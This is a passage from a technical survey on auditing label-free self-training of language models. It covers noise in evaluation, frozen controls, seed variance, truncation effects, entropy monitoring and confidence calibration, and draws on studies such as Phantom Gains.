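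Xu and colleagues relied on such a control in *Phantom Gains*. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 mathematics problems each and compared three sources of training solutions. Majority-vote training kept the model's own solutions that reached the most common of eight answers. STaR kept those that reached the correct answer, which requires labels. Distillation, the positive control, used correct solutions from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. The control was needed because an audit that can't detect learning from a stronger model couldn't show that self-training teaches nothing new.

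### A ledger of gains and losses

The study tracks every problem in a ledger. A problem is *corrupted* if the model solves it at the start but not at the end, and *learned* if the reverse happens. *Stable* problems stay solved or unsolved throughout. The rest are *recovered* (lost, then regained), *transient* (gained, then lost) or *oscillating*. The *corruption-to-learning ratio* is the number of corrupted problems divided by the number learned, so a ratio above 1 means the model lost more problems than it gained.

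The simplest ledger uses one answer per problem from *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. In theory this gives the same answer every time. But when Xu and colleagues ran the untrained model twice on 200 MATH-500 problems, it seemed to lose 9 problems and gain 6, a loss-to-gain ratio of 1.5. On a set of 1,163 problems chosen to be neither easy nor hard for the model, it seemed to lose 120 and gain 100.

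The paired test from earlier would not have raised an alarm, because chance alone gives at least 9 losses in 15 flips about 30% of the time. Noise produces gains as well as losses, so it mainly makes the test less sensitive. The raw number of losses is misleading, and rechecking only the questions the model first got right is worse, because noise can then produce losses but no gains.

### Why greedy answers change

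Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order inside a language model depends on how many requests the server processes together, which varies with how busy it is. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows.

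Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When it used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model, that software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

To find out how much batching contributed to their own flips, Xu and colleagues ran the 200 problems twice with 64 requests at a time and twice with one at a time. The number of flips fell from 16 to 4. The remaining four may be due to other customers' requests, since the model ran on a hosted service.

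Hardware also affects measured accuracy. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's greedy accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that even switching between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware changes greedy outputs.

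Making decoding perfectly repeatable wouldn't solve the problem for an auditor. The frozen control would then show no flips, but even a harmless change to the model's parameters could reverse some near-ties, and those flips would look like effects of training.

### Solve rates instead of single answers

To separate real losses from noise, Xu and colleagues sample 128 solutions to each problem at every checkpoint and calculate the share that are right, the *solve rate*. A problem counts as solved at about 59% or above and as unsolved below about 41%. Each cut-off is two standard errors from 50%. In between, a problem keeps its previous status, so one that slips from 70% to 50% still counts as solved. At the starting checkpoint, problems have no previous status, so the cut-off is 50%.

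This rule reduced the untrained model's apparent changes from 15 to 1 on the 200 problems and from 220 to 9 on the 1,163. The greedy ledger had listed one problem as corrupted even though its solve rate was 89.8% both times.

One random sample per problem is no better than one greedy answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across 20 evaluation runs, with the largest variation on small test sets. Even a dozen samples per problem give a noisy estimate of how often a model solves each one. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) listed the problems that a small model solved at most 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 samples per problem, two such lists shared only 63% to 73% of the problems that appeared on either. They estimated that 90% overlap would take 242 samples per problem.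 Evaluating a single model twice produced about 81% as much disagreement between lists as comparing models trained with different random seeds.

### Problems that seem newly solvable

Researchers often want to know whether training has taught a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. A common measure takes the problems with no right answer among, say, 128 samples before training, and calculates the fraction that have at least one afterwards. Of 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, the untrained model had no right answer for 25. When Xu and colleagues sampled the same model again, it solved 7 of those 25, so it scored 0.280 without any training.

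A problem can seem newly solvable even when the model hasn't improved, because rare successes are easy to miss. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of getting no right answers in 128 tries and a 72% chance of getting at least one in the next 128. Out of 100 such problems, about 20 would go from no right answers to at least one, and so would seem newly solvable.

Requiring two right answers in 128 did not eliminate false discoveries. It removed all seven in that comparison, since each had exactly one right answer, and the untrained model's score fell to zero. Every training run in the study, however, had begun with its own evaluation of the untrained model. Across the 110 ordered before-and-after pairs of these 11 evaluations, the stricter measure averaged 0.058. A majority-vote model had scored 0.048, so its score is no evidence of new ability.

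A control measured once can thus be as misleading as no control. With only four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimated noise level could have been from 0.022 to 0.098, depending on which four were used. Nine evaluations were needed to get reliably within 0.02 of the estimate from all the evaluations.

The final method drops the threshold and pools all 11 evaluations into 1,408 samples per problem. For each problem, *Fisher's exact test* then asks how surprising the trained model's count would be if its solve rate hadn't risen. Suppose the untrained model got 0 right out of 1,408 and the trained model gets 2 out of 128. If the rates were equal, the probability that both successes would fall among the trained model's samples is

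(128/1,536) × (127/1,535) ≈ 0.007.

A single success would give a p-value of 0.083, which is weak evidence. Xu and colleagues tested 60 problems at once, so they adjusted the cut-off to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 5%. When they treated each of the 11 untrained evaluations in turn as if it came after training, the test detected nothing.

On the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most 5 times in 1,408 tries, distillation produced 8 to 11 detectable improvements per run, while the self-training methods and STaR produced at most two. This shows that the test can detect learning and that self-training produced little of it on these problems. Self-training could still teach a model to solve new problems under other conditions. On the 10 problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference between distillation and majority voting was too small to rule out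 chance. The training was also short, at about 270 parameter updates, and used problems much easier than AIME.

### Losses larger than the noise

To make losses visible, Xu and colleagues selected the 1,163 problems from nearly 11,000, keeping those that the model solved about half the time in eight tries. They then remeasured every solve rate from scratch. This matters because a problem chosen for an unusually lucky or unlucky score tends to move back towards its usual one, which would look like a change.

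| Training | Learned | Corrupted | Ratio | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 | 0.61 | 55.0% → 59.0% |
| STaR (true answers) | 149 | 106 | 0.71 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
| None (frozen control) | 10 | 8 | | |

The control in the table has four checkpoints, like the trained models. With only two, it would have shown 5 corrupted problems instead of 8, because noise can change a problem's status at each extra evaluation. Either way, both methods corrupted far more problems than noise can explain, even though both ended with higher average accuracy.

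In 20 comparisons of the untrained model's solve rates, no problem moved by more than 23.4 points. More than half of the losses after training were larger than that: 60 of 88 under majority voting and 58 of 106 under STaR. In one example, the task was to write 199 in binary and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. The untrained model wrote 11000111, counted five ones and three zeros, and correctly answered 2. It gave that answer in 104 of 128 samples. After majority-vote training, the model wrote the same digits but counted six ones, and it was right in only 8 samples. The wrong answer was now the most common one, so another round of majority-vote training would have rewarded it.

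Wrong pseudo-labels can't fully explain such losses, because STaR trained only on solutions with correct final answers and corrupted at least as many problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that corruption requires both unreliable supervision and problems the model can already solve. The STaR result fits poorly with the first condition, unless flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer counts as unreliable supervision. The second condition is better supported. When they trained the model directly on the AIME problems, at least 70% of the majority answers were wrong, but the model lost no problems because it could solve only eight to begin with. An audit therefore needs questions the starting model can answer.

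These counts don't estimate damage in ordinary use, because problems near 50% change status most easily. On the 200 MATH-500 problems, majority-vote training corrupted two and taught three. The results also come from a single model family. For Lin and colleagues' Llama model, 53.8% of MATH-500 problems degraded, which is far too many to be noise. The 0.8% for Qwen3-4B is only about four problems, against two learned, and could easily be noise.

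### The same method with different seeds

Results can vary with the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples. On a common set of 175 problems, three STaR runs with different seeds had ratios of problems lost to problems gained of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45. Majority-vote runs had ratios of 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, with accuracy changes of +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The first majority-vote run gained almost twice as many problems as it lost, but the other two lost more than they gained, so the first run alone would have been misleading.

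An error bar computed from a single run doesn't capture variation between seeds. The 95% interval for the first majority-vote run on the full set, 0.46 to 0.79, accounts for the choice of problems but not for the seed. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three seeds, but detecting small differences between methods can take many more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They calculated from that spread that detecting a 6.3-point difference between two training recipes would take about 11 runs of each, and a 3.2-point difference about 40 of each.

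Repeated runs are necessary for deciding whether a method is safe to use. A team can check whether its current checkpoint is worse than the previous one without repeating the run, but it can't assume that the next run will turn out the same way.

### Answers cut off at the token limit

Evaluations usually limit the length of a solution, and a solution that reaches the limit before giving a final answer counts as wrong. In one example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens cut the share of truncated solutions from 59.2% to 3.0% and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 92.0%. If training makes a model write longer solutions, an unchanged limit can make it look less capable.

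This happened to the distilled model on the 1,163 problems. It had picked up its teacher's wordy style, and after one round the share of truncated solutions rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. By the end, it had apparently corrupted 177 problems, more than any other method. But its accuracy among solutions that finished rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, so the 177 can't be read as a count of real losses. The accuracy figures probably overstate the improvement, because solutions to easier problems are more likely to fit within the limit. Truncation stayed about level for majority-vote training and STaR, so it can't explain their losses.

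Longer outputs can also be a sign of real damage. In another version of majority-vote training, Xu and colleagues used the vote as a reward, as *TTRL* does, on harder problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. All three runs ended in endless repetition, after one, two or three rounds. In one run, the share of majority answers that were correct rose from 77.9% in the first round to 85.1% in the second, and average agreement with the majority rose from 78% to 86%. Over the second round, the share of AIME test solutions that were truncated rose from 47% to 96%, and accuracy fell from 29.5% to 9.0%. The model had produced the second round's votes before that round's update, so the votes could not reflect its effect.

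Measuring output length requires no labels, and in this run it would have revealed the problem a round earlier, when the truncation rate had already risen from 4.5% to 47% but accuracy was still increasing. An auditor who sees such a jump should read some of the truncated solutions, or raise the length limit and test again, to determine whether the model is broken or just writing longer solutions.

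### Using human judgments

Evaluating one method on the 1,163 problems took about 600,000 solutions, which a program compared with known answers. Without an answer key, people would have to supply one reference answer per question, so an audit of 250 short-answer questions would need 250 reference answers, no matter how many samples it scored from the trained model and the frozen control.

Each essay or piece of advice must be judged separately, so 128 samples per prompt would be impractical. The auditor can still run a small frozen control by having the starting model respond twice to 100 prompts and mixing these responses in with the others to be judged. If judges accept the first response but reject the second on 12 prompts, then 12 such losses after training are no more than sampling and inconsistent judging would produce.

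A frozen control can also reduce the number of answers judges have to review. In the batching test, the untrained model's final answer changed on 25 of 200 problems when the server handled 64 requests at once. At that rate, an audit that sends every changed answer to a judge would send about 31 of 250 questions even if training had no effect. Comparing the most common answer among several samples, instead of single answers, would remove many of these false differences without labels.

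## Output entropy and diversity

Every audit so far has needed someone to judge at least some of the answers. *Entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a model's outputs are, requires no such judgment, and training software can log it with very little extra computation. Most self-training loops lower entropy, but a drop is an ambiguous warning sign because entropy falls in the same way whether the model learns the right answer or settles on a wrong one.

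### Uncertainty about the next token

At each position in a solution, a language model gives every possible next token a probability *p*. The entropy of that distribution is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over all tokens. *Policy entropy* is the average of *H* over all positions in the model's own solutions. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training.)

Suppose a model has written "33 + 19 −" in its solution to the earlier counting question. It gives "6" a probability of 97% and three other tokens 1% each, so *H* is 0.17. At the start of the next sentence, it is equally likely to write "So", "Now", "Thus" or "This", so *H* is 1.39. The effective number of choices, exp(*H*), is 1.2 in the first case and 4 in the second. A solution with nine tokens of the first kind for every one of the second has an average entropy of 0.29.

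Real mathematics models have similar entropy values. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, measured an entropy of about 0.25 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Training with true answers brought it close to zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps.

### Varied wording, identical answers

*Answer-level entropy* applies the same formula to final answers. If five of eight solutions end in 46, two in 52 and one in 47, the entropy is 0.90. If all eight agree, it is zero.

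Policy entropy can stay high while answer-level entropy is zero. If a solution has ten places where the model chooses freely among four equivalent phrasings, there are more than a million possible texts, and all of them could end in 52. Policy entropy can also be low when the answers vary. If 99 of 100 tokens are certain and the other is an even choice between subtracting the overlap and ignoring it, policy entropy is only 0.007. But half of the answers are 46 and half are 52, so answer-level entropy is 0.69.

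In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found the first pattern in models trained with true rewards. ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, had higher policy entropy than its starting model (0.52 against 0.44) but much lower answer-level entropy (0.66 against 1.30). Its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Anyone monitoring only policy entropy would have thought the model was becoming less certain.

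Researchers also measure the diversity of the text itself. One score divides the number of different *n*-grams (sequences of *n* words) in a set of responses by the total number of *n*-grams, for each *n* from 1 to 5, and multiplies the five results. Two responses with no repeated words score 1, while two copies of "33 plus 19 is 52" score 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. *Self-BLEU* measures how much each response overlaps with the others, so a high value means low diversity. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the *n*-gram score and policy entropy during training. The score therefore adds little information beyond policy entropy, and both can stay high when a model gives the same wrong answer in many different wordings.

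The gap between pass@*k* and pass@1 is a more useful measure, because it shows how often a model can find a right answer that it doesn't usually give. In Wu, Xuan and colleagues' tests, a later version of ProRL failed on 175 questions that its starting model had solved at least once in a thousand or more tries, and solved only 48 that the starting model hadn't. Noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses. But lucky guesses may explain part of the imbalance, since a model with more varied answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance. Both pass@*k* and pass@1 also require labels, so a label-free monitor can only count different answers, not check whether any of them is right.

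### Why rewards lower entropy

Training changes a token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the fall in entropy by the covariance between how likely a token already is and how much its logit rises. For a small update,

change in *H* ≈ −Cov(log *p*, Δ*z*),

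where Δ*z* is the change in each token's logit and the covariance weights tokens by their current probabilities. Entropy falls when the tokens that gain most are already the likely ones.

Suppose a model subtracts the overlap 80% of the time and skips that step 20% of the time, so its entropy at that point is 0.50. Adding 0.1 to the logit of the more likely option lowers entropy by about 0.022, and adding it to the other option's logit raises entropy by about the same amount. These changes would be the same if the model skipped the step 80% of the time and subtracted the overlap 20% of the time.

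True rewards usually lower entropy because a competent model's likely choices tend to be its better ones. A majority vote lowers it more directly, since it always rewards the most common answer. For confidence-based rewards, *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved that rewarding low token entropy amounts to minimising policy entropy. Under simplifying assumptions, rewarding self-certainty or the average log-probability of a solution lowers it too.

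The covariance formula also predicts entropy changes in real training runs well. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the formula correctly predicted the direction of change for 42 of 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, with a typical error of 13% in the size of the change. But entropy can change even when the reward contains no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gave a model random rewards and found that, without the usual limits on update size, entropy could rise or fall depending on how skewed the model's starting distribution was.

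### The entropy–performance law

Cui and colleagues also fitted a simple law to eleven models from four families:

*R* = −*a* exp(*H*) + *b*,

where *R* is test performance and *a* and *b* are positive constants estimated from the data. Since exp(*H*) can't go below 1, performance can't exceed *b* − *a*. On this account, training trades entropy for performance and stops improving the model when the entropy runs out.

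Cui and colleagues found that in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain. The formula also gives 76% for a model with a starting entropy of 0.3, because a 73% fall takes exp(*H*) from 1.35 to 1.08, which is 76% of the way to 1. This percentage doesn't depend on *a* or *b*.

The law is of little use for detecting silent degradation. It has performance always rising as entropy falls, so it can't describe a model that improves and then gets worse as its entropy falls. Estimating *a* and *b* also requires labels. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate version of the law in which *R* is the average reward. In a majority-vote loop the reward is agreement, so this version would predict that agreement rises, but not whether accuracy does.

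It is also unclear whether low entropy causes the ceiling. If it does, keeping entropy up should improve the final model. Cui and colleagues tried this with two methods that limit updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to their code, the better method raised average accuracy from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. When Jin and colleagues used both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one matched ordinary training at 45.0% and the other reached 43.5%.

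### Entropy and accuracy during training

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with ground-truth answers and compared its entropy with its scores on seven benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that higher entropy always went with a higher score and −1 means that it always went with a lower score.

| Benchmark | Accuracy per try | At least one right in 64 tries |
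|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Lower entropy correlated with much better programming performance but worse instruction-following. On most of the mathematics benchmarks, it was almost unrelated to accuracy per attempt, though it tended to correlate with fewer problems solved in 64 attempts. An alarm triggered by low entropy would therefore need a different interpretation for each task, and finding the right one requires labels.

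In one run, Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value of 0.37, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, ending slightly higher than in the ordinary run. Across all their training variants, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, while average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%, far above the untrained model's 20.4%. The variants at the two extremes of entropy scored 42.3% and 42.7%, so very low and very high entropy may both do some harm, but the differences are small.

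Two training runs with different entropies can also share a weakness that their similar accuracy doesn't reveal. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), two rewards for finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list produced very different entropy curves but similar accuracy. With the higher-entropy reward, nearly every response contained Python code, but the model never worked through the code to get its answer.

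Low entropy is a better sign that learning has stopped. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. Its attempts at each question became so alike that they earned similar rewards, which left almost no training signal. This agent had an outside reward, but a majority-vote loop also loses its training signal when all the samples agree.

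Verma's later runs show why low entropy alone doesn't mean failure. In one run, entropy drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64 while scores on two question sets rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points. Each set had about 36 questions, so the gains are only three and two more correct answers, which is weak evidence of improvement. Verma advises reading entropy alongside validation scores, which a loop without labels doesn't have.

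### Loops that train on their own confidence

*No Free Lunch* tested three confidence rewards on several small models. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, although a model with extensive mathematics training kept improving. The rewards push entropy down throughout training, so falling entropy doesn't show when accuracy starts to drop.

The early gain was mostly in formatting. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B gave 291 right answers before training, 289 after 20 steps and 261 after 40. (The paper prints 235 for step 40, but its breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.) The number of right answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288, then fell to 261. At step 40, a score that counted only properly formatted answers would have looked unchanged from before training, even though the model gave 30 fewer right answers.

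*No Free Lunch* attributes the decline to the loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often have high entropy and start a new line of reasoning. These words did become rarer, but the timing of the drop makes their frequency a poor warning sign. With self-certainty as the reward, their frequency in Qwen2.5-3B's solutions fell from 0.007 to 0.004 in the first 20 steps, when training usually still helped, and then only to 0.003 by step 40.

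Entropy was more informative when measured before training. Blends of a base model and its instruction-tuned version improved with training when their starting entropy was 0.49 or more, but hardly at all when it was 0.44 or less. This result comes from a single pair of models, so the exact boundary may not apply to other models. Still, a team could reasonably expect little from a confidence reward if its model is already very confident.

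More elaborate entropy measures have not given an earlier warning. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) rewarded models for short solutions or for low total entropy. They sorted tokens into two or three groups by how their entropy changed during training, described each solution by its average entropy in each group, and tracked how fast the range of these values expanded. The expansion surged as accuracy collapsed in most runs and after the collapse in the rest, so they call the measure retrospective.

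The collapse can be too quick for a slow trend to give warning. In one run, accuracy on AIME 2024 climbed from 2% to 38.75% by step 165, dropped to 32.5% at step 170 and was below 1% at step 175. In another run, with a smaller model, average solution length gave some warning. It fell from 11,310 tokens to 8,015 by step 65 with no loss of accuracy. By step 85 it was 4,195 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 25% to 18%. Five steps later it was 954 tokens, and accuracy was 8%. An alarm triggered by a halving of length would have gone off at step 85, before most of the damage. However, length was part of this run's reward, so the result probably applies less to loops that reward agreement.

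### One reading, two explanations

Answer-level entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If a model chooses between 46 and 52, and the probability of its more likely answer rises from 60% to 95%, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20 nats whether that answer is right or wrong.

Both kinds of fall happen in practice, even with true rewards. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 answers per question before and after training. Answer-level entropy fell at every difficulty level, including on questions the starting model almost never solved. On the harder questions, the model often settled on wrong answers and became less likely to give even an occasional right one.

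Comparing policy entropy with answer-level entropy narrows down what has changed, but each combination still has a harmless and a harmful explanation.

| Policy entropy | Answer-level entropy | Harmless explanation | Harmful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model has learned the answers | It has settled on wrong answers |
| Steady or rises | Falls | Several methods lead to the right answer | Varied or meaningless text leads to one wrong answer |
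| Falls | Steady | The wording has become more uniform | The model has stopped checking its work |
| Rises | Rises | The model is trying more approaches | Its output is becoming incoherent |

The second row fits the late stage of Shafayat and colleagues' run, when the model wrote near-random text followed by the same answer to almost any question. Reading ten solutions would be enough to recognise that case, but not the first row when the wrong answers are plausible. A fall in answer-level entropy is therefore mainly useful for choosing which questions people should label. Questions whose answers were scattered at first and now all agree are good candidates for a separate group in a stratified audit.

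### Entropy that rises or stays fixed

Entropy can also rise until the model writes meaningless text, as samples in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) show. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the limits on how far one update can change a token's probability and found that accuracy suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it exploded. It argues that an explosion hurts accuracy because a nearly random model rarely produces a solution worth rewarding. A sharp rise is a more useful alarm than a fall because a loop that rewards agreement or confidence normally pushes entropy down, so a rise needs some other explanation.

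Teams often try to prevent a collapse by adding an *entropy bonus*, α*H*, to the training objective, but the right size for α is hard to find. In Jin and colleagues' runs, α = 0.001 reduced the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training. Verma had a similar experience and concluded that no constant bonus works. An adjustable bonus can work. Jin and colleagues kept entropy near a target by raising α whenever entropy was below it and lowering α otherwise.

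Once a team does this, entropy no longer works as a warning signal, because it stays near the target whether the model is improving or getting worse. α is then more useful to log, because it shows how large a bonus is needed to counter the pressure to narrow. But a rising α can't show whether the model is narrowing towards right or wrong answers. Rescaling a model's probabilities to restore its original entropy, as Sumit and colleagues did to correct confidence, hides changes in the same way.

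Other settings also shift entropy without much effect on accuracy. Jin and colleagues let one update increase a token's probability by up to 28% instead of 20%. Final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.54, while average accuracy fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. A team that changes such a setting mid-run needs a new baseline.

### What to log

Policy entropy should be measured on a fixed set of prompts that the loop never trains on, with the same sampling temperature and length limit each time. Otherwise a change in entropy may be due to the prompts or the settings. Xu, Zhao and colleagues report a starting entropy of 0.25, and Jin and colleagues report 0.37, for the same model and the same collection of training problems, so even small differences in set-up matter. Entropy also has to be measured on the model's solutions. Jin and colleagues also measured it on the text of the questions, where its correlation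 with accuracy was only 0.07.

For each prompt, the team should also sample several solutions and log the number of different final answers and their entropy. The number of samples has to stay the same because it limits the maximum answer-level entropy, which is 2.08 nats for eight samples and 3.47 for 32. Counting how often the same answer appears across unrelated questions is also useful. Essays and advice have no final answer to compare, so the team would need another model to group responses by meaning, and that model can make mistakes.

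Length and repetition help explain a change in entropy. Useful measures are the average solution length, the share of solutions that reach the length limit, and the share of five-word sequences that appeared earlier in the same solution. If entropy falls while repetition rises, the model may be padding its solutions with predictable text. Running the frozen control on the same prompts shows how much each measure varies without training.

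Even so, these measures can miss a decline, as entropy and text diversity did in R-Zero's 15-round run.

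## Confidence and calibration

A model's *confidence* in an answer is its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The model is *well calibrated* if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. Self-training often raises confidence. A monitor can measure that rise without labels, but it needs labels to check whether accuracy also rose.

### Three measures of confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual measures into three groups. *Token-based confidence* comes from the probabilities the model gives to its own words. On a multiple-choice question, it can be the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. *Stated confidence* is a number the model writes after its answer, such as "Confidence: 85%". *Agreement-based confidence* is the agreement rate.

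The probability of a whole solution shrinks with every token, so confidence in long answers needs a different calculation. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 72% and "No" 8%, confidence is 72/(72 + 8), or 90%.

Stated confidence is the easiest confidence signal to collect, but it may hardly respond to accuracy. In one training run on trivia questions in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), accuracy fell from 81% to 69% between an earlier and a later stretch of training, while mean stated confidence fell only from 93% to 91%, although the reward penalised miscalibrated confidence. The later questions may have been harder, but a useful measure would have reflected that too.

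### Calibration error and temperature

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers.

| Mean confidence in bin | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
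| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5 points. Because the model is overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals its mean confidence (78.5%) minus its accuracy (67%). The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that fixed bins can bias it substantially.

*Temperature scaling* corrects a model that is consistently too confident. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With *T* = 2, an option at 97% drops to 77% if the other three options are at 1% each. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Choosing *T* normally requires labels, because the best value depends on how often the model is right.

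### Discrimination

Two models can have the same calibration error even if only one model's confidence scores help to find mistakes. In this example, each model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 70 |
| B | 95% | 50 | 45 |
| B | 65% | 50 | 25 |

Both models have a mean confidence of 80% and an ECE of 10 points. Keeping only the more confident half of model B's answers would give 90% accuracy, but model A's confidence provides no basis for choosing which answers to keep.

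*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and model B scores 0.74. Lowering all of model A's confidence scores to 70% would bring its ECE to zero but leave its AUROC at 0.5.

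Sharpening can create ties by pushing many confidence scores close to 100%. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter score that gives no credit for ties. By that measure, model A would score 0 and model B 0.54.

### Five rounds of self-training

In their trivia experiment, Sumit and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination separately. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for two passes over each round's answers, ran the loop with three random seeds, and tested the checkpoints on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

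Before training, the model was right 57.3% of the time with a mean confidence of 96.3%, so the researchers calibrated it first. They fitted a temperature on half of the test questions, measured confidence on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They kept that temperature for later rounds so that any new gap between confidence and accuracy would come from the training.

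After five rounds, accuracy was 56.7%, and AUROC had gone from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise. But mean confidence was 4.9 points above accuracy, and accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers had fallen from 86.7% to 80.0%. That drop is only about eight more errors in 120 answers, so it would be weak evidence alone. However, *average precision*, a ranking measure that gives extra weight to the most confident answers, also fell, from 0.782 to 0.741, and the fall was larger than chance would explain in all three seeds. AUROC barely changed because it gives every pair of answers equal weight.

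Raw expected calibration error (ECE) would have hidden most of this. It started at 39.1 points and rose by only 1.5, because mean confidence was already 96.3% and had almost no room to rise. Raw ECE can also improve while a new problem develops. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, raw ECE fell by 7.2 points. Measured from the calibrated start, however, the model had become underconfident by 19 points.

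Many loops probably start from an overconfident model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base models from five families with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many high-confidence errors, and the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.8 to 26.2 points.

### Where the extra confidence came from

Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more confident. Take a model that gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. A training step on A raises the log-odds of A by an amount proportional to 0.4, and a step on B lowers them by an amount proportional to 0.6. Since A comes up 60% of the time, the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. In general, if the model gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), the expected gradient is

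Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Random sampling still moves the model, but nothing pushes it steadily in one direction.

The standard loop departed from this ideal by training on each answer twice. By the second pass, the model has changed, so the answer is no longer a fresh sample from it, and the repetition pulls the model towards that answer. The loop also used *top-p sampling*, which keeps the smallest set of likely tokens with a total probability of at least 95% and discards the rest. A token with a probability of 95% or more is therefore always chosen. This happened for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so sampling became more deterministic as the model sharpened.

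Sumit and colleagues removed each departure in turn and measured the entropy of the generated answers.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

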